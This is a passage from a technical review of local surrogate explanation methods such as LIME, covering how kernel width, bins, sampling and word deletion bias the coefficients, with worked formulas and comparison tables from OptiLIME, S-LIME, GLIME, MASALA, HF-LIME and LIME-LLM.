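| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The radius of the test sphere was 5% of the distance from the explained point to the farthest point in the data, although the paper also gives it as 20% for the half-moons.

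Narrowing the kernel achieved nearly as much as the new method on the half-moons data, but little on the four real data sets. The number of features may explain the difference, because a narrower kernel only reduces the weight of distant samples and does not move any closer. With a kernel width of 0.5 and the explained point at the data mean, 5,000 samples have a combined weight of 1,000 when there are two features, but only 1.6 when there are ten. A local fit with ten features therefore requires drawing samples near the explained point.

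Laugel and colleagues measure local fidelity by how often the surrogate and the model agree on classifications, which favors a surrogate built from samples drawn at the decision boundary. On the logistic curve, the slope at the boundary is more than five times the slope at $x = 3$. The boundary slope is useful to someone who wants to know what would reverse a confident decision, but it overstates how much the output responds to small changes in the case being explained.

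### Bins and a linear model

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, asked whether LIME works when the model is already linear, $f(x) = a^\top x + b$. Such a model has no curvature, so any failure must have another cause. They kept the quartile bins but simplified the rest. The samples come from one normal distribution with the same spread in every feature, the weights depend on the actual distance from the explained point instead of on the bins, and the regression has no penalty. With many samples, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

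$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of the samples that fall in the explained point's bin, and $\theta_j$ depends on where the bin lies relative to the centre of the weighted samples. The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr).$$

The two means are the weighted averages of feature $j$ inside and outside the bin. The coefficient therefore measures how much the output differs between the explained point's bin and everywhere else. It is proportional to the slope $a_j$, so it is correctly zero for a feature the model ignores.

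But the factor in brackets can take almost any value. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight irrelevant features added and a kernel width of 1. The two slopes are equally steep, but the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero, so the explanation in effect gave $x_2$ no influence on the model's output.

This happens at one particular width, where the centre of the weighted samples coincides with the middle of the bin. Such a width exists only if the middle of the bin lies between the data mean and the explained value. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 10x$, the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the explained value is 0.5. The quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.67, and the formula gives these coefficients:

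| Kernel width | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Very large | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −2.7 |

The output rises with the feature everywhere, but at a width of 0.3 the coefficient is negative. The explained value is closer to the upper edge of its bin, so a narrow kernel gives most of the weight outside the bin to samples just above it. This makes the mean output outside the bin higher than the mean inside. Using a smaller neighbourhood is the usual remedy for curvature bias, but here it makes the explanation worse.

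The surrogate's output at the explained point is usually wrong as well. A binned surrogate gives the same value to every point in a box, meaning the points that share the same bins, while a linear model's output varies across the box. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula implies that the surrogate returns the model's output at the weighted average of the samples in the box. In the example with a width of 1, the surrogate returns 3.3 instead of the correct 5. Garreau and von Luxburg repeated their own experiment 100 times and found that the errors clustered around the non-zero value they had predicted. More samples make the error more consistent but don't remove it, although errors from different features may cancel by chance.

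They expected LIME to behave worse on more complicated models. In one test on a nonlinear model trained on Boston house prices with 13 features, the coefficients at a kernel width of 1 roughly matched the linear theory.

### What the width controls in the default version

This first analysis did not use LIME's default weights. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) repeats it with the default weights, as the library stood in April 2022, and gets a different result for a linear model. The default weights depend only on how many features fall in a different bin from the explained point, so all the other bins of a feature get equal weight. Each feature's coefficient is then its slope times the difference between its mean in the explained point's bin and the unweighted average of its means in the other bins. The kernel width cancels out, so a badly chosen width cannot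 erase a feature of a linear model in default LIME.

The number of bins can change a feature's coefficient and even reduce it to zero. If the training data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the explained value is 1, four bins give a coefficient of 3.3 times the slope. With five bins, the value falls in the middle bin, whose mean equals the average of the other bins' means, so the coefficient is zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran this case with ten features, changing from four bins to five pushed every coefficient close to zero.

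Their equations also show that the width cancels for any additive model (one that sums a separate function of each feature), however curved those functions are. The width matters only when features interact. Even then, narrowing the kernel mainly keeps the other features in their bins and cannot distinguish values within a bin. In default LIME, the bins determine how local the explanation is along each feature, so a more local explanation requires more bins or no binning.

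With wide bins, curvature can still reverse a coefficient's sign. On the surface $x^2$, with the same four bins from −10 to 10, the slope at an explained value of 3 is 6. If the samples spread evenly within each bin, as they do in the R version of LIME that SLDS LMU's *LIME and Sampling* describes, the average output is 8.3 in the explained point's bin and 41.7 in the other three. The coefficient is therefore −33. This correctly shows that the model's output is lower on average in this bin than in the others, but a reader who takes the coefficient as a slope will wrongly conclude that raising the feature lowers the output. A straight surface with the same slope would have given a positive coefficient with these bins.

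For models with interactions, the width can also change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a model trained on wine-quality data, and one feature's coefficient changed sign. All the coefficients shrank to zero at very small widths and stabilized at large ones. They therefore recommend a large width and consider the default satisfactory. (They write the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which for ten features is 2.7 instead of 2.4, but the difference hardly affects the argument.) A large width makes explanations more stable but gives up most of their locality, because each coefficient is then the average output in the explained point's bin minus the average output in the other bins, taken over the whole range of the data.

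In one of their examples, they trained a decision tree on a function that is flat except for a single bump, then used LIME to explain points far from the bump. Some of these points shared a bin with the bump along the first feature. For those points, LIME gave that feature a large coefficient even though the function was flat around them. They suggest using weights based on actual distances, which might reduce the problem. However, their first analysis used such weights, and there the wrong width could erase a feature from the explanation.

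Default LIME also gives every point in a box the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Patients with temperatures of 37.6 and 38.4 °C may get identical explanations, but if a bin edge lies between 38.4 and 38.5 °C, patients at those two temperatures may get very different ones. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest this could account for earlier reports that LIME's explanations changed sharply between neighbouring points.

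These results about bins apply to the tabular version of LIME with its default settings. Laugel and colleagues' results apply to users who switch the bins off, for whom the choice of width matters. Molnar shows a model with one feature for which three widths give a positive, a negative and a near-zero coefficient at the same point. He calls the choice of neighbourhood an unsolved problem and advises users to try several widths and judge whether the explanations make sense, which is hard if they don't already understand the model. Later methods choose the width automatically from the fit or the stability of the surrogate. LIME needs no bins for text because a word is either present or absent, but this also means it cannot change a word by a small amount.

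## Tuning the width by fit and stability, 2020 to 2026

A user who has no reason to trust a fixed width can try several and keep the one that scores best. From 2020 onwards, researchers automated this search using two scores, R-squared and stability. Stability is how closely the coefficients agree when LIME explains the same input again with new random samples. As the width shrank, R-squared rose towards 1 in one study but fell in another until every coefficient was zero. Both can happen because a narrower window contains less curvature, which raises R-squared, but also less signal, which lowers it.

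### The OptiLIME search

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, first measured how R-squared and stability depend on the kernel width in a problem with one feature. They took 20 points between 0 and 10 on the curve $y = x\sin x + 10$, fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to them, and used the polynomial as the black box. They then ran LIME on each point at many widths. Both scores varied from run to run, so they fitted a smooth logistic curve to each. As the width grew, the R-squared curve fell at every point and the stability curve rose, with average errors of 0.005 and 0.026 respectively.

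They had expected both patterns. Taylor's theorem implies that a line fits a wider stretch of a curve less well. They expected stability to rise because of a textbook regression result that a coefficient varies less between samples when the feature is more spread out. That result assumes that the errors around the line stay the same size. The polynomial has no noise, so its errors come from curvature and shrink as the window narrows. The rise in stability is therefore supported more by the experiment than by the theory.

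To balance fit against stability, OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that reaches an R-squared target set by the user, since that kernel should also be the most stable. Each width's score equals its R-squared up to the target, and any excess is subtracted from the target, so the score is highest when R-squared equals the target. On the polynomial, with a target of 0.9, the search tried 20 random widths and 40 guided ones and settled on a width near 0.3.

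Visani and colleagues also tried the method on a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years, trained on 79 features of 14,407 Americans. They explained the predictions for two people chosen at random, again with a target of 0.9. An extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk for the 65-year-old and 0.79 points for the 49-year-old. The search produced a narrower kernel for the younger person, probably because the model's prediction surface curves more near that person, and the explanation was less stable. Some of the difference between the two age effects may come from the different kernel widths, since a wide kernel can exaggerate or shrink a coefficient. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

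### When the coefficients vanish

Gaudel and colleagues got the opposite result two years later. Before proposing S-LIME, they ran ordinary tabular LIME, with the bins switched off, on a random forest that classifies wines. At a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. At 0.75 and at 100 the coefficients were not zero, but the features came in a different order of importance. They plotted R-squared against the width for two wines. It never exceeded 0.6, and at narrow widths the surrogate became a constant. (The two papers define the kernel differently, so a width of 0.3 in one is not the same as 0.3 in the other.)

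Much of this is due to the weights. At a width of 0.1, nearly all the weight fell on the explained point, and a slope can't be estimated from a single point. Visani and colleagues had already noticed a second cause in their toy problem. LIME's ridge regression minimizes the weighted squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared coefficients. When the weights are tiny, the error term is tiny too, so the total is smallest when the coefficients are close to zero.

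With one feature, measured from the explained point, the penalty multiplies the least-squares slope by

$$\frac{S}{S+\lambda}, \qquad S = \sum_i w_i u_i^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$ and $u_i$ is its change in the feature. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, derive essentially this factor from Bayesian regression, in which the penalty amounts to a prior belief that the coefficient is zero. LIME's default $\lambda$ is 1. In the earlier example with ten features and a kernel width of 0.5, 5,000 samples had a combined weight of 1.6. There $S$ is about 0.32 for each feature, and the penalty cuts the coefficients to roughly a quarter of their size.

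The wine forest's output also changes in flat steps, so even a perfect local fit would eventually return zero coefficients as the width shrinks. None of these causes affected the polynomial experiment, at least once Visani and colleagues dropped the penalty, as they recommend. Noise in a language model's answers is another cause, which neither study had to deal with.

### R-squared against the radius

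Noise alone is enough to make R-squared fall at both ends. Take a quadratic surface in one dimension, $f(x_0+u) = f(x_0) + gu + \tfrac{1}{2}Hu^2$, and draw many changes $u$ uniformly from $[-r, r]$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each output. The variance of the outputs has three parts. The slope contributes $g^2r^2/3$, the curvature contributes $H^2r^4/45$, and the noise contributes $\sigma^2$. The parts simply add up, because $u$ and $u^2$ are uncorrelated when sampling is symmetric. A straight line accounts only for the first part. Writing $a = g^2/3$ and $b = H^2/45$ gives

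$$R^2 = \frac{ar^2}{ar^2 + br^4 + \sigma^2} = \frac{a}{a + br^2 + \sigma^2/r^2}.$$

In the second form, $br^2$ grows with the radius and $\sigma^2/r^2$ shrinks. Their sum is smallest, and R-squared highest, at

$$r^2 = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{b}}.$$

At that radius $br^4 = \sigma^2$, so curvature and noise contribute equally to the variance the line leaves unexplained. The gradient affects the peak's height but not the radius at which it occurs. The same formula holds with several features, except that $a$ becomes a third of the sum of the squared slopes and $b$ becomes $\sum_j H_{jj}^2/45 + \sum_{j<k} H_{jk}^2/9$, so interactions between features also lower R-squared.

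Without noise, the term $\sigma^2/r^2$ disappears and R-squared falls steadily from 1 as the radius grows, which is the OptiLIME pattern. A ridge penalty can produce a peak even without noise. The table compares the cases for $g = 0.3$ and $H = 1$. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the penalty is LIME's default of 1, applied to 100 equally weighted queries.

| Radius | $R^2$, neither noise nor penalty | $R^2$, noise only | Average slope, noise only | $R^2$, penalty only | Slope, penalty only |
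|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

R-squared is nearly the same with noise as with the penalty, but the explanations are very different. With noise, the slope is correct on average at every radius, because a quadratic surface does not bias it under symmetric sampling, whereas the penalty shrinks the slope to about a quarter of its true value at the narrowest radius. An R-squared of 0.43 is therefore not enough to tell whether the coefficient is roughly right or far too small.

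A low R-squared also means different things at narrow and wide radii. At a radius of 1, the true slope runs from −0.7 at one end of the window to 1.3 at the other. The average slope of 0.30 doesn't show this change of sign, but the R-squared of 0.57 correctly indicates that a line fits poorly. At a radius of 0.1, the slope stays between 0.2 and 0.4, so the line describes the surface well and the low R-squared comes from noise. The user can distinguish the two cases by asking each question 25 times and averaging the answers, which raises R-squared from 0.43 to 0.94 at a radius of 0.1 but leaves it at 0.57 at a radius of 1.

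This causes problems for an OptiLIME search on a noisy model. Every R-squared value below the peak occurs at two radii. In the example, R-squared is 0.57 at radii of 1 and about 0.13, and the search has no criterion for choosing between them. The peak is only 0.83, so a search with a target of 0.9 would return the peak.

Whether the peak is a good radius for the coefficient depends on how the user draws the queries. With 100 random queries, the fitted slope varies around 0.30 with a standard deviation of about 0.035 at a radius of 0.1, 0.015 at 0.37 and 0.033 at 1. The most reliable slope comes at a radius of about 0.33, close to the peak. With matched pairs of queries, which remove the tilt from curvature, the standard deviation keeps falling, to 0.009 and then 0.003. The widest radius then gives the best estimate of the slope even though its R-squared is well below the peak. (On a real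 surface, the bias from third derivatives sets a limit.)

### The same balance in training

The formula also appears in research on training language models. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, study a method that makes 30 copies of a model, adds small random changes to each copy's parameters, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. If the changes are too small, noise hides the differences between the copies. If they are too large, curvature distorts them. The best size $s$ minimises

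$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} + \frac{s^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(Q^2),$$

where $Q$ is the curvature of the score. This is the sum that appears in the formula for R-squared, with $b$ replaced by its value for normally distributed changes. In a test with the model Qwen 2.5 7B on Sudoku puzzles, changes of intermediate size gave the best results after 300 rounds of training.

For this kind of training, maximising R-squared is the right target because the method divides the scores by their standard deviation. This makes the expected progress along the gradient equal to the step size times the square root of R-squared. Computing a surrogate's coefficient involves no such division, so this reason for maximising R-squared does not apply to surrogates.

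Dailey and colleagues ran the models with all randomness switched off, but the score still jumped over distances much smaller than the changes they were making, and they treated these jumps as noise. Repeating a query would not average the jumps out, because the same model would give the same answer. They changed the model's parameters and not its inputs, so the result does not show that a language model's answers jump as much when someone edits a prompt. If they do, a user could not make the radius very small even with a perfectly repeatable model.

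### Sampling near the point

If distant samples with tiny weights cause the collapse, not drawing them should prevent it. S-LIME draws every sample at a distance comparable to the chosen width and weights them all equally. For tabular data, it adds normally distributed noise to the features. For images and time series, it fades each segment partway towards black or zero, whereas LIME removes it completely. Because fading changes segments in only one direction, curvature biases the image and time-series coefficients in proportion to the sampling radius.

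Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods on several kinds of data, giving each method the width at which its average R-squared was highest. Some of the results were:

| Model and data | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, diabetes | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Neural network, COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| ResNet, brightness of stars over time | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| VGG16, handwritten digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
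| Random forest, COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree, COMPAS | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Most of the smooth models gained a great deal, but the models made of flat steps gained almost nothing. The best width could also differ between inputs to the same model. For three inputs to ResNet, a deep neural network, R-squared peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a simple logistic regression, one width suited every input. This supports choosing the width separately for each explanation, as OptiLIME does, at least for complicated models.

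*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) calculates how small LIME's weights become for photographs. LIME switches off each image patch with a probability of one half. With 20 patches and the default width of 0.25, a sample that has lost half its patches gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and one that has lost a single patch gets about $10^{-7}$. Only about two samples in 100,000 have lost one patch or none, so the ridge penalty almost entirely determines the explanation.

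They moved the weighting into the sampling. In the version called GLIME-Binomial, each patch stays on with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\nu^2}},$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, and all samples count equally. With unlimited samples it would give the same coefficients as LIME. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small, normally distributed changes around the image.

Tan and colleagues compared stability by explaining 100 photographs with ten random seeds each and measuring how much the 20 most important patches overlapped between runs, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. At a width of 0.25, LIME's overlap was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, while both versions of GLIME gave stable lists with 200 to 400. LIME's R-squared was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and GLIME's was higher. Removing the ridge penalty made LIME only slightly more stable, because too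 few samples had substantial weight to determine all the coefficients. Removing the weights helped much more. The advice in *OptiLIME* to drop the penalty is therefore sound, but it isn't enough to make LIME stable when there are many features.

The stability of GLIME-Binomial at the default width is somewhat suspect. With $\nu = 0.25$, the formula switches off a given patch about once in nine million samples. For an image with 40 patches and 1,024 samples, only about one run in 200 would include any altered images. In the other runs, the model would receive 1,024 copies of the original, so the explanation would be stable but contain no information about which patch matters. If the experiments followed the published formula, the overlap of 0.998 at this width means little. The overlap of 0.772 at a width of 0.5, where each sample loses about 0.7 patches on average, is more believable. GLIME-Gauss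 had an overlap of about 0.91 at every width from 0.25 to 5. It allows arbitrarily small changes to a patch, whereas GLIME-Binomial can only leave a patch on or switch it off.

Ten people also rated how well explanations of correct predictions matched their intuition, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. GLIME averaged 3.37 out of 5 and LIME averaged 2.96.

BayLIME, a method by Zhao and colleagues, keeps LIME's sampling but changes the penalty so that it pulls the coefficients towards values the user supplies instead of towards zero. These values may come from explanations of similar inputs or from a different explanation method. Because they do not depend on the kernel width or the random samples, the explanations vary less with both. But when the samples carry little weight, the explanation mostly repeats the supplied values, so its stability is not evidence that it is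 right.

This approach is harder to apply to text. Tan and colleagues also found GLIME-Binomial more stable than LIME on 100 film reviews, but the method still works by removing whole words. Gaudel and colleagues state that S-LIME cannot be defined for text because it requires inputs that can change continuously.

### Neighbourhoods that follow the model

All these methods use a neighbourhood of one shape and adjust its size. *MASALA*, a 2024 workshop paper by Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, instead bases the neighbourhood's boundaries on the model's behaviour. Its method plots the model's predictions for existing records against each feature and divides the feature's range into sections where the trend is roughly straight. To explain one input, it collects the records that fall in the same section as that input on every feature, and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions for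 them. The method has no kernel width to choose and uses no random sampling, so the same input always gets the same explanation.

They tested MASALA on two models, one predicting the remaining life of jet engines and the other predicting air temperature at Heathrow Airport. The comparison included LIME and CHILLI, an earlier method of theirs that draws samples resembling the training data. The error is the difference between the surrogate's output and the model's output at the explained point, averaged over 20 inputs. Consistency measures how well repeated explanations agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

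| Method and width | Error, engines | Error, weather | Consistency, weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 0.1 | 70.84 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| LIME, 1.0 | 66.95 | 4.66 | 0.94 |
| CHILLI, 1.0 | 60.53 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| MASALA | 35.94 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

MASALA had a much lower error on the engine data than any other method at any width, but LIME with a narrow width did better on the weather data. LIME's weather results also followed the OptiLIME pattern, as the wider setting gave a worse fit but better consistency.

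This error is a weak test, though, because it measures only the surrogate's value at one point and ignores its slopes, which provide the explanation. A constant surrogate equal to the model's output at that point would have zero error. LIME at a width of 0.1 scored zero on the weather data, even though its coefficients changed considerably from one run to the next. Anwar and colleagues chose this measure because they reasonably distrust fidelity scores computed on artificial samples.

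Using existing records also brings back two older problems. The effects of correlated features are hard to separate, and when there are many features, few records are close to the explained point on all of them.

### Curved surrogates

Another option is to keep a wide neighbourhood and use a nonlinear surrogate. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) present HF-LIME, which fits a sum of hinges, functions that are zero on one side of a chosen value and rise in a straight line on the other. The sum can follow a bend. HF-LIME samples directly from a ball around the explained point, as the existing method LEMON does with a linear surrogate.

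They tested the three methods on five data sets with three kinds of model and six kernel widths, and measured the root mean squared error on 50,000 new samples from the neighbourhood. HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average, and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's was 47% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement over LIME therefore came from sampling nearby, and the hinges added less. For a neural network trained on the wine data, at a width of 1, the errors were 0.262 for LIME, 0.205 for LEMON and 0.106 for HF-LIME. At a width of 0.1, LEMON and HF-LIME were nearly equal, at 0.007 and 0.008.

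Other researchers have used decision trees as surrogates, including Sokol and Flach in LIMEtree (2025). Shrestha and colleagues object that trees approximate smooth curves poorly, but they did not include a tree in their comparison.

Root mean squared error can be used to compare methods at the same width, but not to choose the width, because the outputs vary less in a small neighbourhood and any surrogate has a smaller error there. On the quadratic surface without noise, a constant that ignores the feature has an error of 0.017 at a radius of 0.1, while the best line has an error of 0.149 at a radius of 1. R-squared corrects for this by dividing the squared error by the variance of the outputs. Researchers were still using it to measure local fidelity in 2026, when Yao and colleagues recommended it and Chen and colleagues reported it for LAMP.

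A curved surrogate is also harder to read. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature into one number. If it does this by adding them, the number can be misleading. For example, a straight line with a slope of 0.3 is the sum of a hinge that rises to the right with coefficient 0.3 and a hinge that rises to the left with coefficient −0.3, and these coefficients add up to zero. A reader would need to see the hinges separately to know which way the model's output moves.

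A quadratic surrogate avoids that problem because it keeps one slope per feature and reports the bend separately. In the noisy example with a radius of 1, adding a squared term raises R-squared from 0.57 to 0.99, but the slope at the explained point still averages 0.30, the same as with the straight line. The large gain in R-squared therefore doesn't reflect a more accurate slope, though the squared term does show that the slope changes sign within the window.

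## Language model inputs: removing words is a large perturbation

A user can change a numerical input such as a patient's temperature by a tenth of a degree, but the smallest deletion from a sentence is a whole word, and deleting a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning. A language model turns words into lists of numbers internally, and those numbers could change slightly, but a user who sees only the model's replies cannot access them. Most explanation methods for text also delete many words at once. When words affect the output jointly, this produces a discrete version of curvature bias, with the share of deleted words as the radius.

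### How LIME samples a text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe LIME's default sampling procedure in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. For a text with $d$ distinct words, LIME picks a number $s$ from 1 to $d$ uniformly at random, then deletes every occurrence of $s$ randomly chosen words. The average sample therefore loses about half of the text's distinct words.

LIME then gives each sample a weight based on the cosine distance, which measures the angle between the sample's list of ones and zeros and the original list of ones. The weight depends only on how many words are missing:

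$$w(s) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The default kernel width $\nu$ is 0.25. (The software writes it as 25 because it multiplies distances by 100.) At that width, a text missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing three quarters gets 0.14. In long texts, a given word is present in about 70% of the weighted sample. The kernel gives more weight to fuller texts, but much of the fit still comes from texts missing many words.

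Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Newer software uses similar settings. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, by default perturbs each word with a probability of 0.5 and fits its surrogate to 100 altered texts.

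### Words that depend on each other

Suppose a film review contains the words "must" and "see". Each adds 0.1 to the model's probability that the review is positive, and having both adds another 0.4. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, the output is

$$f = c + 0.1\,z_1 + 0.1\,z_2 + 0.4\,z_1 z_2.$$

Deleting "must" from the full review lowers the output by 0.5, because the model loses both the word's own 0.1 and the joint 0.4.

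Now suppose the user keeps each word independently with probability $p$, gives every sample equal weight and fits a linear surrogate. The joint term can be rewritten as

$$z_1 z_2 = p\,z_1 + p\,z_2 - p^2 + (z_1-p)(z_2-p).$$

The last product averages zero and is uncorrelated with both words, so the surrogate leaves it in the errors. The rest is already linear. The coefficient of "must" is therefore

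$$b_1 = 0.1 + 0.4\,p,$$

which is 0.30 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.46 at $p = 0.9$. It falls short of the true effect by $0.4(1-p)$.

One-sided sampling of a continuous feature causes the same kind of error, because its bias also grows in proportion to the radius. Deletion is always one-sided because the explained text already has every word present. The text is therefore at a corner of the space of possible samples, while the surrogate measures slopes somewhere inside that space. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) shows that, in general, an effect that requires $m$ words together enters each word's coefficient multiplied by $p^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping each word. If a five-word phrase has an effect only when complete, a fit at $p = 0.5$ assigns each word a sixteenth of the effect, even though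 deleting any one of the five from the full text would remove all of it.

In LIME, the share of words kept varies from sample to sample, so the formula changes slightly. For a long review, Mardaoui and Garreau's equations for two interacting words imply a coefficient for "must" of 0.30 with a very wide kernel and about 0.35 at the default width.

The bias can also reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose "bad" on its own lowers the output by 0.3, but having both "not" and "bad" adds a further 0.5. In a review that says "not bad", deleting "bad" lowers the output by 0.2, so the word supports the positive verdict. But its coefficient at $p = 0.5$ is $-0.3 + 0.25 = -0.05$, which suggests that it counts against that verdict.

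Interactions can arise even in a linear classifier. Many older classifiers score each word by its frequency in the text and its rarity elsewhere, then rescale the scores so that their squares add up to 1. When LIME deletes half the words, the scores of the remaining words increase so that their squares still add up to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate that LIME's coefficients for a linear model of this kind are about 1.36 times each word's actual contribution. The factor is nearly the same for every word, so the words' ranking stays the same.

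Deleting fewer words makes the perturbation smaller but the coefficient estimates noisier. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ queries, the noise adds roughly $\sigma^2/(n\,p(1-p))$ to the variance of a coefficient, where $p$ is the probability of keeping each word. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies this term by 2.8, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies it by 25, because few samples then lack any given word.

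Leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, removes the interaction bias altogether. But if a user divides $n$ queries equally among a 100-word text and its 100 shortened versions, the estimate of each word's effect has a variance of $202\sigma^2/n$. Randomly deleting half the words in each query reduces this to $4\sigma^2/n$, because every query gives information about every word. The second figure leaves out the variance that unmodelled interactions add under random deletion. For a contract of several thousand words, leave-one-out may need more queries than anyone will pay for.

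### The case for wide removal

Leave-one-out can also miss words that affect the output. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone raises the output by 0.6, but both together raise it no further. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, even though deleting both would lower the output by 0.6. The linear surrogate gives each word a score of $0.6 - 0.6p$.

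| Share of words kept | Coefficient of "must" | Coefficient of "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Only one word deleted | 0.50 | 0 |

Mardaoui and Garreau studied a small decision tree that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, no single deletion changes the output. At $p = 0.5$, a linear surrogate gives "food" a coefficient of 0.75 and the other two 0.25 each, which summarizes the tree reasonably well. When they ran LIME on a similar tree, it gave large coefficients to the words the tree uses and coefficients near zero to the other words in the review.

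Wide removal measures what a word contributes across many shortened versions of the text, a quantity with a respectable basis in game theory. Shapley values divide a joint result among the players of a game. To compute them for a text, one adds the words in a random order, records how much each raises the output, and averages over all orders. "Must" adds 0.1 if it is added before "see" and 0.5 if after, so its Shapley value is 0.30. Averaging $0.1 + 0.4p$ over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the same number. Marichal and Mathonet show that $p = 0.5$ corresponds to another measure from game theory, the Banzhaf index. The two measures agree for pairs of words but not for longer phrases. In the five-word phrase, each word's Shapley value is a fifth of the joint effect, while its Banzhaf index is a sixteenth.

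*Explaining by Removing* (2020) places LIME and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, among 26 methods that simulate removing features. A companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), treats how a method summarises the results as a separate choice. A method can do this by removing features one at a time, computing Shapley values or fitting an additive model. On this view, 0.30 is biased only if it is read as an estimate of what would happen if "must" disappeared from this particular review.

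Readers will naturally want to know that, though, and the first row of the table shows the problem. "Must" and "superb" have the same coefficient, but deleting one lowers the model's output by 0.50 and deleting the other does not lower it at all. Adding a coefficient for each pair of words would separate the two cases, but a text of 100 words would then need 4,950 extra terms. Removing many words at once also means averaging over fragments that nobody would write, and the model's outputs on those may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text.

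### Fluent replacements

In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) try to avoid sentence fragments by replacing words instead of deleting them. They still choose which words to keep and which to change, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes replacements that leave the sentence fluent. Each choice of words produces exactly one new sentence, and the kept words must stay the same. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets a language model paraphrase freely, which can change vocabulary, syntax and tone together and makes it hard to attribute an effect on the model's decision to any one word.

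LIME-LLM uses 20 new sentences per explanation. In half of them, the replacement words are meant to preserve the classifier's label, and in the other half they are meant to push the sentence towards a different label. Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts, all correctly labelled by BERT-base classifiers, which are small by current standards. People had marked the words that justified each label. The score is the probability that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

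| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM did better than integrated gradients without needing access to the classifier's internals. Its gain over LIME on grammar makes sense, because deleting random words from an ungrammatical sentence usually leaves another ungrammatical sentence. LLiMe's score for hate speech means little, since the method produced no valid explanation for 86% of those texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

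The size of the gain over LIME is less certain. Mihaila and colleagues say they ran LIME at its default kernel width and give that width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. If they used 0.75 in the text version, a 20-word sentence with one word removed got a weight of only 0.3%, so LIME had almost no usable samples.

The test also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a classifier might rely on words that no person would mark. The method's design may even bias it towards human judgement. To get a different label, it preferentially replaces words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, so those words are the ones missing when the output flips.

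A fluent replacement can also be a large change. If the language model replaces "terrible" with "great", the coefficient combines the effect of losing one word with the effect of gaining its opposite, and it will usually be larger than the effect of a deletion. Interactions between words also remain, because the method still changes several words at once. With only 20 samples, the data can't determine all the coefficients for a sentence of 20 distinct words, so the coefficients depend partly on the regression penalty.

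### Varying fewer words

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses long documents. In one example, a user wants to find the few words in a contract of about 6,000 words that led a model to identify the governing law. An ordinary surrogate with one feature per word would need thousands of queries just to get as many outputs as it has coefficients.

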